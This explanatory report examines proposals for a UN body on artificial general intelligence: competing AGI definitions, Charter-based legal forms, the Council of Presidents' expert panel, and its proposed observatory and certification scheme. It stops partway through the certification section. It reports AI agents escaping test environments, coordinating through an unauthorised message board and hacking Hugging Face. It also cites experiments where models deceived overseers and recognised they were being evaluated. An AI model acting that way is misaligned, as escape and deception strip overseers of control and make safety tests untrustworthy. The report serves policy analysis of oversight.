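# Proposals for a United Nations Body on Artificial General Intelligence

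## What AGI means in UN documents and what kinds of body the UN can create

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Since 2024 a group of former diplomats and AI researchers has asked the United Nations to treat AGI separately from AI in general. The request began with the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (the Council of Presidents), an association of former presidents of the Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote. The Council can advise the UN but cannot make decisions for it. It convened nine experts, the AGI expert panel, under Jerome Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the panel's requests: an Assembly session on AGI, an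 observatory to follow its development worldwide, and a scheme for certifying AGI systems as safe. The panel also wanted the UN to consider a convention and an agency.

The UN bodies that exist so far cover all kinds of AI, not only AGI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), made up of 40 experts who assess AI research. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance at which the panel presents its report.

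Both grew out of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from government, business and civil society, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity-building network, a fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. An international AI agency was not among them. The report discussed one only in a closing reflection, under a heading with a question mark.

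The main events run as follows.

- October 2023: Guterres convened the Advisory Body.
- December 2023: its members issued their interim report, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023).
- 21 March 2024: the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a date given in RTR's *International Organisations and AI*, a page by the Austrian regulator.
- September 2024: the Advisory Body published its final report.
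- September 2024: member states committed themselves to a scientific panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which Just Security summarised.
- End of October 2024: the Council of Presidents, meeting in Seoul, called for a panel of AGI experts.
- April 2025: the AGI expert panel delivered its report to the Council in Bratislava.
- 28 May 2025: the panel made the report public.
- 26 August 2025: the Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025) recorded that day.
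- 1 July 2026: the UN Scientific Panel released its preliminary report, covered in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva, with more than 30 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI due to attend.
- 21 September 2026: the UN Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief, on a break-in by AI agents.
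- 21 September 2026: 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.
- 22 September 2026: President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI.
- 23 September 2026: the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

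The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts mentions of AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in that September's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. AGI has received much less attention. In May 2026, Glenn was still listing a special session on AGI as something for member states to request.

### Definitions of AGI

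Supporters of a UN body for AGI have used the term in different senses. The founding text is the former presidents' Seoul Declaration. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, by the blogger David Wood (dw2, 2025), reprints the relevant part. The presidents conceded that there is no universally accepted definition, but wrote that most experts would accept "a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code, and act autonomously", and that solves many novel problems about as well as people or better. They added that AGI "does not exist yet", that many experts expected it within one to five years, and that the new panel should focus on this future AI and leave present systems to others.

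The opening sentence of the AGI expert panel's report, in its Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), describes systems able to equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. It refers only to performance and omits two of the earlier conditions, that a system can rewrite itself and that it can act on its own. Six months later, Glenn restored both in The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He described an AGI that edits its code "to become recursively more intelligent", meaning that each improvement helps it make the next one. He placed AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in a grey area between narrow and general AI.

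Glenn (2026) turned the competing definitions into three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing to the Council of Presidents in May 2026. Early AGI is defined word for word as AGI was in 2025. Mid AGI, which Glenn thought was two to five years away, can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. Later AGI is the transition to artificial superintelligence "beyond human control".

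Under the early definition, AGI has arrived. The strongest models of late 2026 equal or beat skilled people at mathematics, programming and much other computer work, which are diverse cognitive tasks by any ordinary reading. Glenn came close to granting this in May, when he noted that "some say we have achieved AGI". But the answer depends on how many cognitive tasks a definition covers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the usual meaning as matching or exceeding humans across "the full range" of cognitive tasks, while *AGI*, a note by the AI evaluation group METR, uses "the vast majority". Under the ITU's wording, a system that remains worse than humans at one kind of cognitive task is not AGI, however strong it is at others.

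Whether AGI in the Seoul sense partly exists already or does not yet exist depends on the phrase "edit its code", which the presidents did not explain. Present systems can already act autonomously and find novel solutions. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents did both when they got out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model that writes software for training its successor meets a loose reading of "edit its code". A strict reading requires a system that alters itself without a company's involvement, which is roughly what Glenn estimated to be two to five years away.

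AGI has not yet arrived. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), provides a usable test for loss of control, which it says occurs when people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous system, keep it within limits or shut it down. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but the brief warns that this does not guarantee control over more capable agents. It does not predict whether a severe loss of control will occur.

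The choice of definition matters a great deal for a body with "AGI" in its mandate. Under the early definition, the body should already exist, and it would study the same frontier models as the UN Scientific Panel, which weakens the argument that AGI is a neglected topic. Under the mid definition, it would have precursors to monitor but nothing to certify yet. A mandate that took effect only at later AGI would be useless, because humans would by definition have lost control by then. If only AGI needs a certificate, developers also have a strong incentive to claim that their products are not AGI. Governments may not use terms consistently either. Trump announced in his September speech that AI was now "officially called super intelligence", though the leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

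Tying a mandate to what systems can do is probably safer than tying it to the term "AGI". Glenn's briefing gives one list of such capabilities, which he credits to the head of Microsoft AI. Under it, a system should be shut down when it can, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. These conditions are far from precise, but inspectors could use evidence to argue about each one, and a government that does not believe AGI is possible could still agree to them.

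### Five functions

"A UN body on AGI" can mean at least five different jobs, and the proposals often bundle them.

Assessing research is the most modest job. Experts read published studies and tell governments what the studies show and how strong the evidence is. The UN Scientific Panel does this, and it needs little beyond scholars, a secretariat and some money. Monitoring developments means following new models, new capabilities and accidents as they happen. The AGI expert panel's observatory would do this and send early warnings to member states. The two jobs can overlap, as when the UN Scientific Panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. But monitoring soon requires information that companies have not published. In 2024 the Advisory Body complained of the gap in knowledge between the companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else.

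A certifier goes further and vouches for a particular system, which requires access to the system and a standard to judge it by. The Advisory Body found that the organisations writing AI standards have no agreed definition of basic terms such as "safety" or "transparency", so a UN certifier would first have to define them. Governments make rules through negotiation, and technical experts only advise them. Enforcing rules means identifying and penalising those who break them. Each of these jobs requires more of states than the one before it, and the legal forms open to the UN differ mainly in how many of the jobs they allow a body to do.

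### Legal forms and voting rules

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost anything and "make recommendations", but the Assembly cannot order a government to open a laboratory to inspectors. It can run its own affairs by resolution, and under Article 17 it approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay.

Article 18 bases majorities on the members present and voting, and requires two-thirds for "important questions" and a simple majority for everything else. Its list of important questions includes budgetary questions and recommendations on international peace and security. If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 129 votes and a simple majority is 97. In practice the numbers are lower, since the Assembly does not count abstentions as votes.

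| Form | Charter article | Who must agree | Does its output bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special session of the Assembly | 20 | The Security Council, or a majority of all members, or the Assembly by its own vote | No |
| Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | 22 | Normally a simple majority of members voting | No |
| Specialised agency | 57 and 63 | States that ratify its founding treaty, then the UN's Economic and Social Council and the Assembly | Its members only, as far as the treaty provides |
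| Body with its own treaty outside Article 57, such as the IAEA | None | States that ratify the treaty; the Assembly approves any link to the UN | Its members only, as far as the treaty provides |

Holding a special session of the General Assembly does not in itself create a new body. According to a United Nations legal memorandum of December 1977, supporters can get a special session in two ways. If they collect requests from member states while the Assembly is not deciding the matter itself, they need a majority of the whole membership, which is 97 states today. If the Assembly decides during a session, the ordinary majorities of Article 18 of the UN Charter apply. *Mini Trip Report Korea* (Glenn, 2024) describes a plan that came out of Seoul, the goal of which was a special session. Such a session would focus attention on AGI and perhaps involve heads of government, but the Assembly could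 create the same bodies in a regular session.

Article 22 is the quick route to creating an institution, because it lets the Assembly set up whatever subsidiary organs it "deems necessary". The Assembly also set up the UN Scientific Panel by resolution. The 1977 memorandum helps supporters, because the UN's lawyers held that a decision does not become a "budgetary question" merely by costing money. The two-thirds threshold would apply only later, if the organ were to be funded from the regular budget. Opponents could argue that a resolution on AGI is a recommendation about peace and security, which needs the same majority, or persuade a simple majority to add the topic to the categories that require two-thirds. The cheapest of the AGI expert panel's ideas, a study of whether an agency is feasible, would not need a new organ, because the Assembly routinely initiates studies under Article 13.

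A UN body can be funded from outside the UN budget. UNCITRAL's *Operationalization of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution* gives the example of the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, which the General Assembly created by resolution in December 2016. The bank is funded by voluntary contributions, and Türkiye provides its premises and much of its funding. The note, in which the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission compares legal forms for an unrelated centre, observes that organs financed this way have trouble planning for the long term. This form would suit an observatory reasonably well, and also a certification scheme if it were voluntary for developers.

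Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and UNESCO, are more independent and take longer to set up. States must first negotiate and ratify a founding treaty. The UN can start that process, since Article 59 of the United Nations Charter has it initiate negotiations for new agencies "where appropriate". The Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that coordinates economic and social work, then agrees terms with the new agency under Article 63, and the General Assembly approves them. For example, the UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, began as an organ of the Assembly. The Assembly asked for talks on making it a specialised agency in a 1979 resolution, and the Economic and Social Council authorised a negotiating committee in 1983, according to the UN's record of practice under Article 63. An agency for AGI would also be hard to fit under Article 57, which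 covers agencies in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields", because much of the worry about AGI concerns security.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate that advocates of an AGI agency most often mention, does not fall under that article. The UN System Chief Executives Board states in *The Constitutional Background* that the IAEA "is not a specialized agency within the meaning of the Charter". It has its own treaty, the Statute, and a separate agreement in which the United Nations (1957) recognised it as the agency responsible for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. UNCITRAL's secretariat puts the chemical weapons inspectorate and the World Trade Organization in the same class. States can found such a body without a vote of the Assembly, and the Assembly cannot make a state join. The same is true of a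 framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The Assembly can adopt the text, but the convention binds only the states that ratify it.

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can bind states without their consent. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions, and under Article 11 the General Assembly must refer to it any question of peace and security that calls for action. But the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto a Council decision. A body created by treaty would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind those two countries only if they ratified it. If they stayed out, the body's inspectors would have authority mainly in countries where little advanced AI is developed. Even states that join such a body give up less control than the word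 "inspectorate" suggests. The IAEA's Statute, in the text published by Britain's FCDO (1958), requires the agency to work with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

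## The case for a separate UN process on AGI

The main argument for a UN process on AGI, separate from the UN's work on AI in general, comes from the Council of Presidents and nine experts appointed by its chairman, the former South Korean prime minister Han Seung-soo. They want the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and hope that new institutions will follow.

### The Council and its Seoul Declaration

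Former presidents of the General Assembly formed the Council to offer the UN their diplomatic experience. Scoop's *Past General Assembly Presidents Voice Concern At Threat Of UN's Marginalization* dates its founding to November 1997, though dw2 gives the year as 1992. The Council later lapsed, and its members revived it in October 2022. They speak for themselves, not for their governments. Even Fair Observer's sympathetic *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026) calls the Council a nonprofit.

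Governments have been wary of giving the Council official standing. In 2009 Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine proposed making it an observer in the Assembly, a status that lets an organisation attend meetings but not vote. Some delegations objected that the Council was not an intergovernmental organisation and so could not meet the Assembly's criteria. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary. In April 2025 the former presidents still hoped for observer status.

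Press coverage has confused the Council with the UN. The warning about AGI came from nine experts advising the Council, an association of former office-holders, and UN member states had not voted on it. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless began with "the United Nations has warned".

Nine former presidents attended the Seoul meeting at the end of October 2024. They spent much of their declaration on the wars in the Middle East, Ukraine and Sudan. A news-agency report in The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) gave the AI decision one sentence and did not mention AGI. The declaration itself is specific: it calls for a panel of AGI experts to provide "a framework and guidelines" for the Assembly to consider. (Governments adopted a different Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024, which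 the UK government published.)

The former presidents wanted the panel to build on earlier work and not to duplicate it. dw2 reprints their list, which is long:

- the AI principles and other efforts of UNESCO, the OECD, the G20, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative now run jointly with the OECD
- the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023
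- the Advisory Body's recommendations, the Global Digital Compact and two General Assembly resolutions
- the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testing bodies
- the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI

These efforts, the former presidents wrote, "have focused more on narrower forms of AI".

The experts' instructions left little room for a different main recommendation. Under the terms of reference, annexed to the panel's report, they were to stress the urgency of AGI and help mobilise the Assembly. The terms also described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), with 230 signatories, had already called for a special session seven weeks before the Seoul meeting. Glenn, who runs that organisation, then addressed the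 former presidents in Seoul and went on to chair the panel. The panel's call for a session is therefore weak evidence that nine people independently concluded one was needed, though their reasons may still be good.

### The panel and its report

The terms of reference asked for five to eight members, and Han appointed nine:

- Jerome Glenn (United States), chair
- Renan Araujo (Brazil), a lawyer and research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
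- Yoshua Bengio (Canada), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, who now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea), technical adviser to his country's AI safety institute
- Lan Xue (China), a dean at Tsinghua University and chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States), a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the standard AI textbook
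- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), a technology investor, member of the Advisory Body and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), a former member of parliament who chairs The Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch
- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), an international lawyer at the Future of Life Institute

Bengio and Russell gave the panel scientific credibility, and Lan Xue gave it a link to Chinese policymaking that few Western-led groups have. But four of the nine members had ties to The Millennium Project or the Future of Life Institute, which were already campaigning on the subject. No member came from Africa, the Arab states or South Asia, although the panel's report stresses the inclusion of all countries.

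The experts met online from January 2025 and presented an interim report in April at the Council's meeting in Bratislava, which a record 14 former presidents attended. The Council responded in one paragraph of a declaration that also covers Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. The former presidents welcomed the interim report, asked the panel to finish it soon, and wanted Han to send it to the President of the Assembly "for consideration and further action". At Slovakia's request, the UN circulated the declaration to member states as the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). Any member state can have a letter circulated this way, and circulation does not commit the Assembly to the letter's contents.

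The Millennium Project published the final report on 28 May, said that the President of the Assembly had received it, and predicted official UN briefings in the coming months.

### The argument

The report is short, and its reasoning is easiest to follow step by step. The Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, contains the whole text.

1. AGI may well arrive within this decade.
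2. Some of the harm it could do would be irreversible.
3. Governments take years to build institutions.
4. Existing international efforts deal with narrower AI.
5. Only the UN brings every state together.
6. The General Assembly should therefore meet on AGI, and soon.

At that meeting states would also consider the institutions that the panel proposed.

The panel listed six outcomes it wanted governments to prevent. People could permanently lose control of AGI systems. States or terrorists could use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction. Attackers could turn it against power grids, banks and hospitals. A few countries or companies could gain lasting economic and political dominance. Misuse of AGI, or AGI pursuing its own aims, could threaten human existence. Finally, humanity could miss out on the benefits of well-managed AGI, such as faster medical research and an end to poverty.

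### When AGI might arrive

All nine experts thought that AGI might well come within the decade, though they acknowledged that people disagree about the date. Slides for a talk in Turku, published by The Millennium Project (2025), give the panel's view as within five years. The slides base this on the largest research investments in history and on "scaling laws", which are regularities in how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. The report itself also cites the growing use of AI in AI research and METR's work on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

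None of this establishes when AGI will arrive. Scaling laws predict how well a model will do at its training task, but someone still has to judge what score would amount to AGI. Many of the forecasters the panel's chair often quotes run AI companies, which raise money on the expectation of AGI. In early 2025, the panel's forecast was among the earliest even within that group. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was then talking of five or ten years.

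Forecasts have since moved in the panel's direction. In his May 2026 briefing to the Council, Glenn noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had brought his estimate forward from 2030 to 2028. Glenn's own estimate for AGI that rewrites its own code works out to between 2028 and 2031, and by the panel's looser definition AGI has arguably already arrived. The premise is only that AGI *may* come within the decade, which is now hard to dispute. The remaining uncertainty is about self-improving systems, which worry the panel most.

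### Which harms are irreversible

The six outcomes differ greatly in how permanent they would be. Engineers can rebuild a power grid after a cyberattack, at great cost. Inequality can last for generations, but governments have reduced it before. The loss of benefits may only be a delay. Loss of control and human extinction are the clear cases of irreversible harm, and a weapon of mass destruction could cause others.

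The outcomes also differ in whether they require AGI. People can use present AI systems to attack a network or seek help with a weapon, and governments already discuss both dangers without reference to AGI. The panel partly concedes this when it writes that today's risks come mostly from human misuse, while AGI could carry out harmful plans by itself. So the case for a *separate* process depends mainly on loss of control. The other outcomes make AGI sound more alarming, but they are much weaker reasons to give it its own forum.

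In 2025, the panel's evidence for loss of control was deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in advanced models, and it cited experiments by the evaluation group Apollo Research. In one set of tests, the researchers gave models a goal and created situations where deceiving their overseers would help to achieve it. Glenn lists five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that used deceptive strategies. In other tests, a Claude model often recognised that it was being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The experiments showed that models can deceive, but they were weaker evidence about how often models would do so in ordinary use, and weaker still about whether people could stop them. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is stronger evidence because nobody staged it, although people did regain control.

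The premise still holds, because an irreversible harm can justify precautions even when its probability is modest. That probability is very hard to estimate. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which repeats much of the panel's case, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. This is one executive's guess, and there is no method for checking it.

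### How long institutions take

Treaties and international agencies take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957. That was quick for a new inspectorate, and both superpowers wanted it. If states began work on an AGI agency in 2027 and matched that pace, it would open around the end of 2030, near the end of Glenn's range for self-improving AGI.

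Scientific panels can be faster. The Club of Rome signatories warned in their March 2026 letter that the UN Scientific Panel would need "a full year to produce initial results", by which time AI would have advanced several generations. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after the letter (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The signatories were right that the UN is slower than the AI industry, but they overestimated the delay.

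The panel argued that states should start early because negotiations take a long time. But if capable systems arrive in 2028, any institution that states have not yet begun to design will probably be too late for the first of them, and governments will have to rely on existing bodies. The panel did not say what should happen in the meantime, apart from the session.

### Whether other efforts neglect AGI

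The former presidents' claim that existing efforts concern narrower AI was about half true when they made it. It fit UNESCO's recommendation on ethics and the Assembly's first AI resolution, whose title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". But the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, were concerned with "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models, which are not narrow whether or not anyone calls them AGI. They wrote of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping such models under control. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI that Bengio was already chairing for some 30 governments when he joined the AGI expert panel.

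Glenn has since strengthened the claim. The Seoul text said other efforts had focused *more* on narrower AI, but he wrote in a November 2025 article for The Club of Rome that "none address the big gorilla in the room". By then the World Economic Forum had a council devoted to AGI. The Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* page lists the council's October 2025 paper on timelines, risks and international coordination.

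Glenn had better grounds for complaint about the UN itself. In May 2026 he told the Council that, according to Bengio, the UN Scientific Panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said most members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and some resisted "what is more hypothetical". He expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. Four months later the Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control, and the Security Council took up the safety of increasingly capable AI. So scientists and diplomats at the UN are now discussing the danger that most concerned the AGI expert panel.

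States have not agreed on any UN text with binding rules for developers to follow before building or releasing a system that might escape control. If AGI is neglected in December 2026, the neglect is in the lack of such rules, which more attention alone will not fix.

### Who belongs to the UN

No other forum has nearly as many members as the UN. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, looked at which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, GPAI, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI likewise concluded that "whole parts of the world" had been left out of the conversation.

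Leaving out 118 countries is a serious defect if the purpose is to share the benefits of AGI or decide what risks humanity should accept. It matters less for preventing loss of control, where the countries that host the leading developers matter far more. Almost none of the 118 are among those hosts, and by UNCTAD's count only nine rank in the top 60 AI nations. The United States and China could agree on safety limits without the other 191 UN members, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear arms. The panel found it hard to imagine global coordination without UN leadership, but it did not discuss such an agreement as an alternative.

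States can also belong to the UN without agreeing to global control of AI. The United States is a member but rejects any such scheme, so a forum of all states would have some members that want it to do nothing.

### What a special session could produce

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that states should act together and soon. The panel still has to show that a special session is a good way to begin.

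The Assembly's special session on HIV/AIDS, held in New York from 25 to 27 June 2001, is among the strongest precedents supporters could cite, because it clearly produced more than a declaration. Governments adopted a Declaration of Commitment with dated targets. Its targets for 2005 included cutting HIV prevalence among young people in the worst-affected countries by a quarter and raising yearly spending on the epidemic in poorer countries to between $7 billion and $10 billion. Governments also backed a new global health fund, which opened in January 2002 as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They missed several of the prevention targets, but spending in 2005 was within the target range.

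The session had a great deal of help. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had called for the fund in April 2001, and President George W. Bush had pledged the first $200 million in May, before the session opened. Effective drugs existed and their prices were falling. UNAIDS, a UN programme that had been working on the epidemic since 1996, could track what countries did afterwards. The session gave a deadline and a public platform to a coalition that already had money, a plan and the support of the richest country.

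An AGI session in 2027 would have few of these advantages. The UN Scientific Panel could perhaps report on progress, as UNAIDS did. But no government has offered to pay for an observatory, the United States is opposed, and researchers have no remedy for loss of control comparable to the HIV drugs available in 2001. The likely result is therefore a declaration. It might still be worth having if it committed states to a feasibility study or to opening treaty talks, but diplomats would have to agree on a draft beforehand.

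The Assembly also has more places to discuss AGI than it did when the panel wrote. The panel argued that a session on AGI would fulfil member states' 2024 promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance, but the Global Dialogue has since met. The UN Scientific Panel can also brief the full Assembly up to twice a year under its founding resolution. A United Nations transcript shows the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opening one such meeting with the co-chairs. Any delegation can ask about loss of control at these meetings. A special session would bring more senior people and more publicity, but that is a smaller advantage than being the only forum would have been.

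### The campaign since 2025

Supporters promoted the report in the months after its publication. The Millennium Project said in November 2025 that it had held briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the President of the Assembly, and that the report was available in nine languages.

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, an association best known for its 1972 study of the limits to economic growth, published its open letter. "AGI is not a future problem", said Paul Shrivastava, the association's co-president, in Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). The letter's 43 signatories include the economist Kate Raworth and many researchers in sustainability and futures studies, but Glenn is the only member of the AGI expert panel. The signatories addressed the letter to the President of the Assembly, the Secretary-General, his technology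 envoy and the co-chairs of the UN Scientific Panel. Besides a special session, they asked for a working group on AGI within the UN Scientific Panel. They also wanted the President's office to brief member states on the AGI report and distribute it immediately, which suggests that the official briefings predicted in May 2025 had not taken place.

The Council kept its access to the Assembly's leadership. Baerbock met its chairman in New York in April, as QNA's *President of 80th Session of UN General Assembly Meets Chairman* reported. In May Glenn gave the Council a list of possible next steps, under the heading "For Discussion":

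- more letters from the Club of Rome, which he marked with a question mark
- a request by member states for a special session
- an AGI working group in the UN Scientific Panel
- a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, on which Villalobos was leading work at the Future of Life Institute
- a draft resolution setting up a "Committee of the Willing" to study the feasibility of an agency
- a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, to write model laws for licensing AGI

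The treaty and the resolution are the most useful items, because they would give diplomats something to negotiate. The request for a session is the only item the Council cannot supply, because only states can make it. As of December 2026, more than two years after the first open letter, no government appears to have done so. Lack of interest in AI does not explain this, since most speakers in that September's general debate mentioned the subject and leaders pressed for stronger safeguards, as Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. Perhaps governments prefer to work through the bodies they have just created, or see little point in a session that the United States would oppose. A request from one country would only be a start, because a session normally needs majority support.

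## An observatory and a certification system for AGI

The AGI expert panel's report has only two sentences on what its proposed Global AGI Observatory would do, and the text under its certification heading does not describe the proposed certification system.

### What the observatory would do

In the English text that dw2 reprints, the observatory would "track progress in AGI-relevant research and development" and give member states "early warnings on AI security". The experts wanted it to use the expertise of the UN Scientific Panel and of UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. A later passage, in UNCPGA's Dutch edition, adds that the observatory would support the Scientific Panel's work, so the experts evidently expected each to help the other. They did not say which research counts as AGI-relevant, what would trigger a warning, or who would run the observatory.

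Members of the UN Scientific Panel could advise the observatory on which measures of progress are sound and explain what a warning meant after it was issued. They could supply little early information themselves, because they work mainly from published research.

UNESCO's methodology is a stranger choice because it assesses countries rather than AI models, so it would never detect a new capability. It is a questionnaire that helps a government judge whether its laws, institutions and infrastructure are ready for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It could usefully show which governments have staff able to act on a warning, but the panel did not say whether it had this in mind.

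An observatory could track indicators like those the OECD has published, which compare AI capabilities with human ones. It could also track cybersecurity. According to a July 2026 briefing paper on the World Economic Forum's site, new frontier capabilities may show up there before they show up in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. The break-in at Hugging Face that same month is consistent with this claim. But the most important signs of self-improving AGI, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do without people, would appear inside companies, where outsiders see little of them.

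### Where its information would come from

To warn governments in time, the observatory would need to know about training runs in progress, the results of internal safety tests, and accidents. Unlike a scientific assessment, it could not rely on published studies for long, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it and chooses what to publish about it. Some of this information is commercially secret, and some would be dangerous to publish. An observatory that relied on public sources would be cheap and could open quickly, but it would mostly repeat existing work such as the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

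Without cooperation from the United States and China, an observatory would miss most of the information it was set up to collect. According to a speaker in a United Nations transcript from July 2026, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held another 15%.

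Voluntary reports from developers would be the quickest source of information, since they need no new law. But a company decides what to report and when, and it has the most reason to withhold bad news. One participant in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) suggested rewarding developers who accept monitoring with early access to the most advanced chips. The UN has no chips to offer, so a government with influence over chipmakers would have to provide this reward.

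National authorities can compel companies to report, and can keep secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which developers tell their own government about planned frontier training runs, their security measures, their large data centres and the results of their safety tests. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. An election can end such an arrangement, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the US executive order whose reporting duties Belfield was building on. The scheme also selects models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Belfield conceded that the case for this approach would weaken if algorithms improved significantly. They have kept improving, so a developer can now build a more capable model below the same threshold.

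Governments also hold back information about their own defence and intelligence work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws often exempt both fields, and that the rules that do apply are frequently unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. A government that learns of a powerful new capability in a civilian model may also prefer to keep it secret to preserve an advantage.

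A treaty could require states to report and let inspectors check. Belfield discusses one method of checking, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditors learn nothing else about its work. But some states might stay out, and those that join do not always report promptly. For example, the International Health Regulations require 196 states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website.

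National authorities are probably the best starting point. A few governments could share reports in confidence, and the observatory could pass on what they agreed to release. This would do much less than the panel's global early-warning service and would need American and Chinese consent, but it could begin without a treaty.

### National licences and a UN certificate

The panel's report has a heading for an "International System of Best Practices and Certification for Secure and Trustworthy AGI", but the text beneath it repeats a sentence about the need for governance from elsewhere in the report. The English and Dutch versions have the same text, so this looks like an editing mistake that the translators copied. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn gives the missing content in a set of slides. The certification system would identify best practices and certify AGI "security,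 development, and usage". It would verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, is under control, does not deceive people, and was built securely.

The slides do not say who would certify whom. The Millennium Project's earlier study does, and its model works as follows.

1. A developer submits its AGI to an independent audit and proves that it is safe and aligned with recognised values.
2. The national authority licenses the AGI and keeps checking it, through unannounced inspections and auditing software built into the system.
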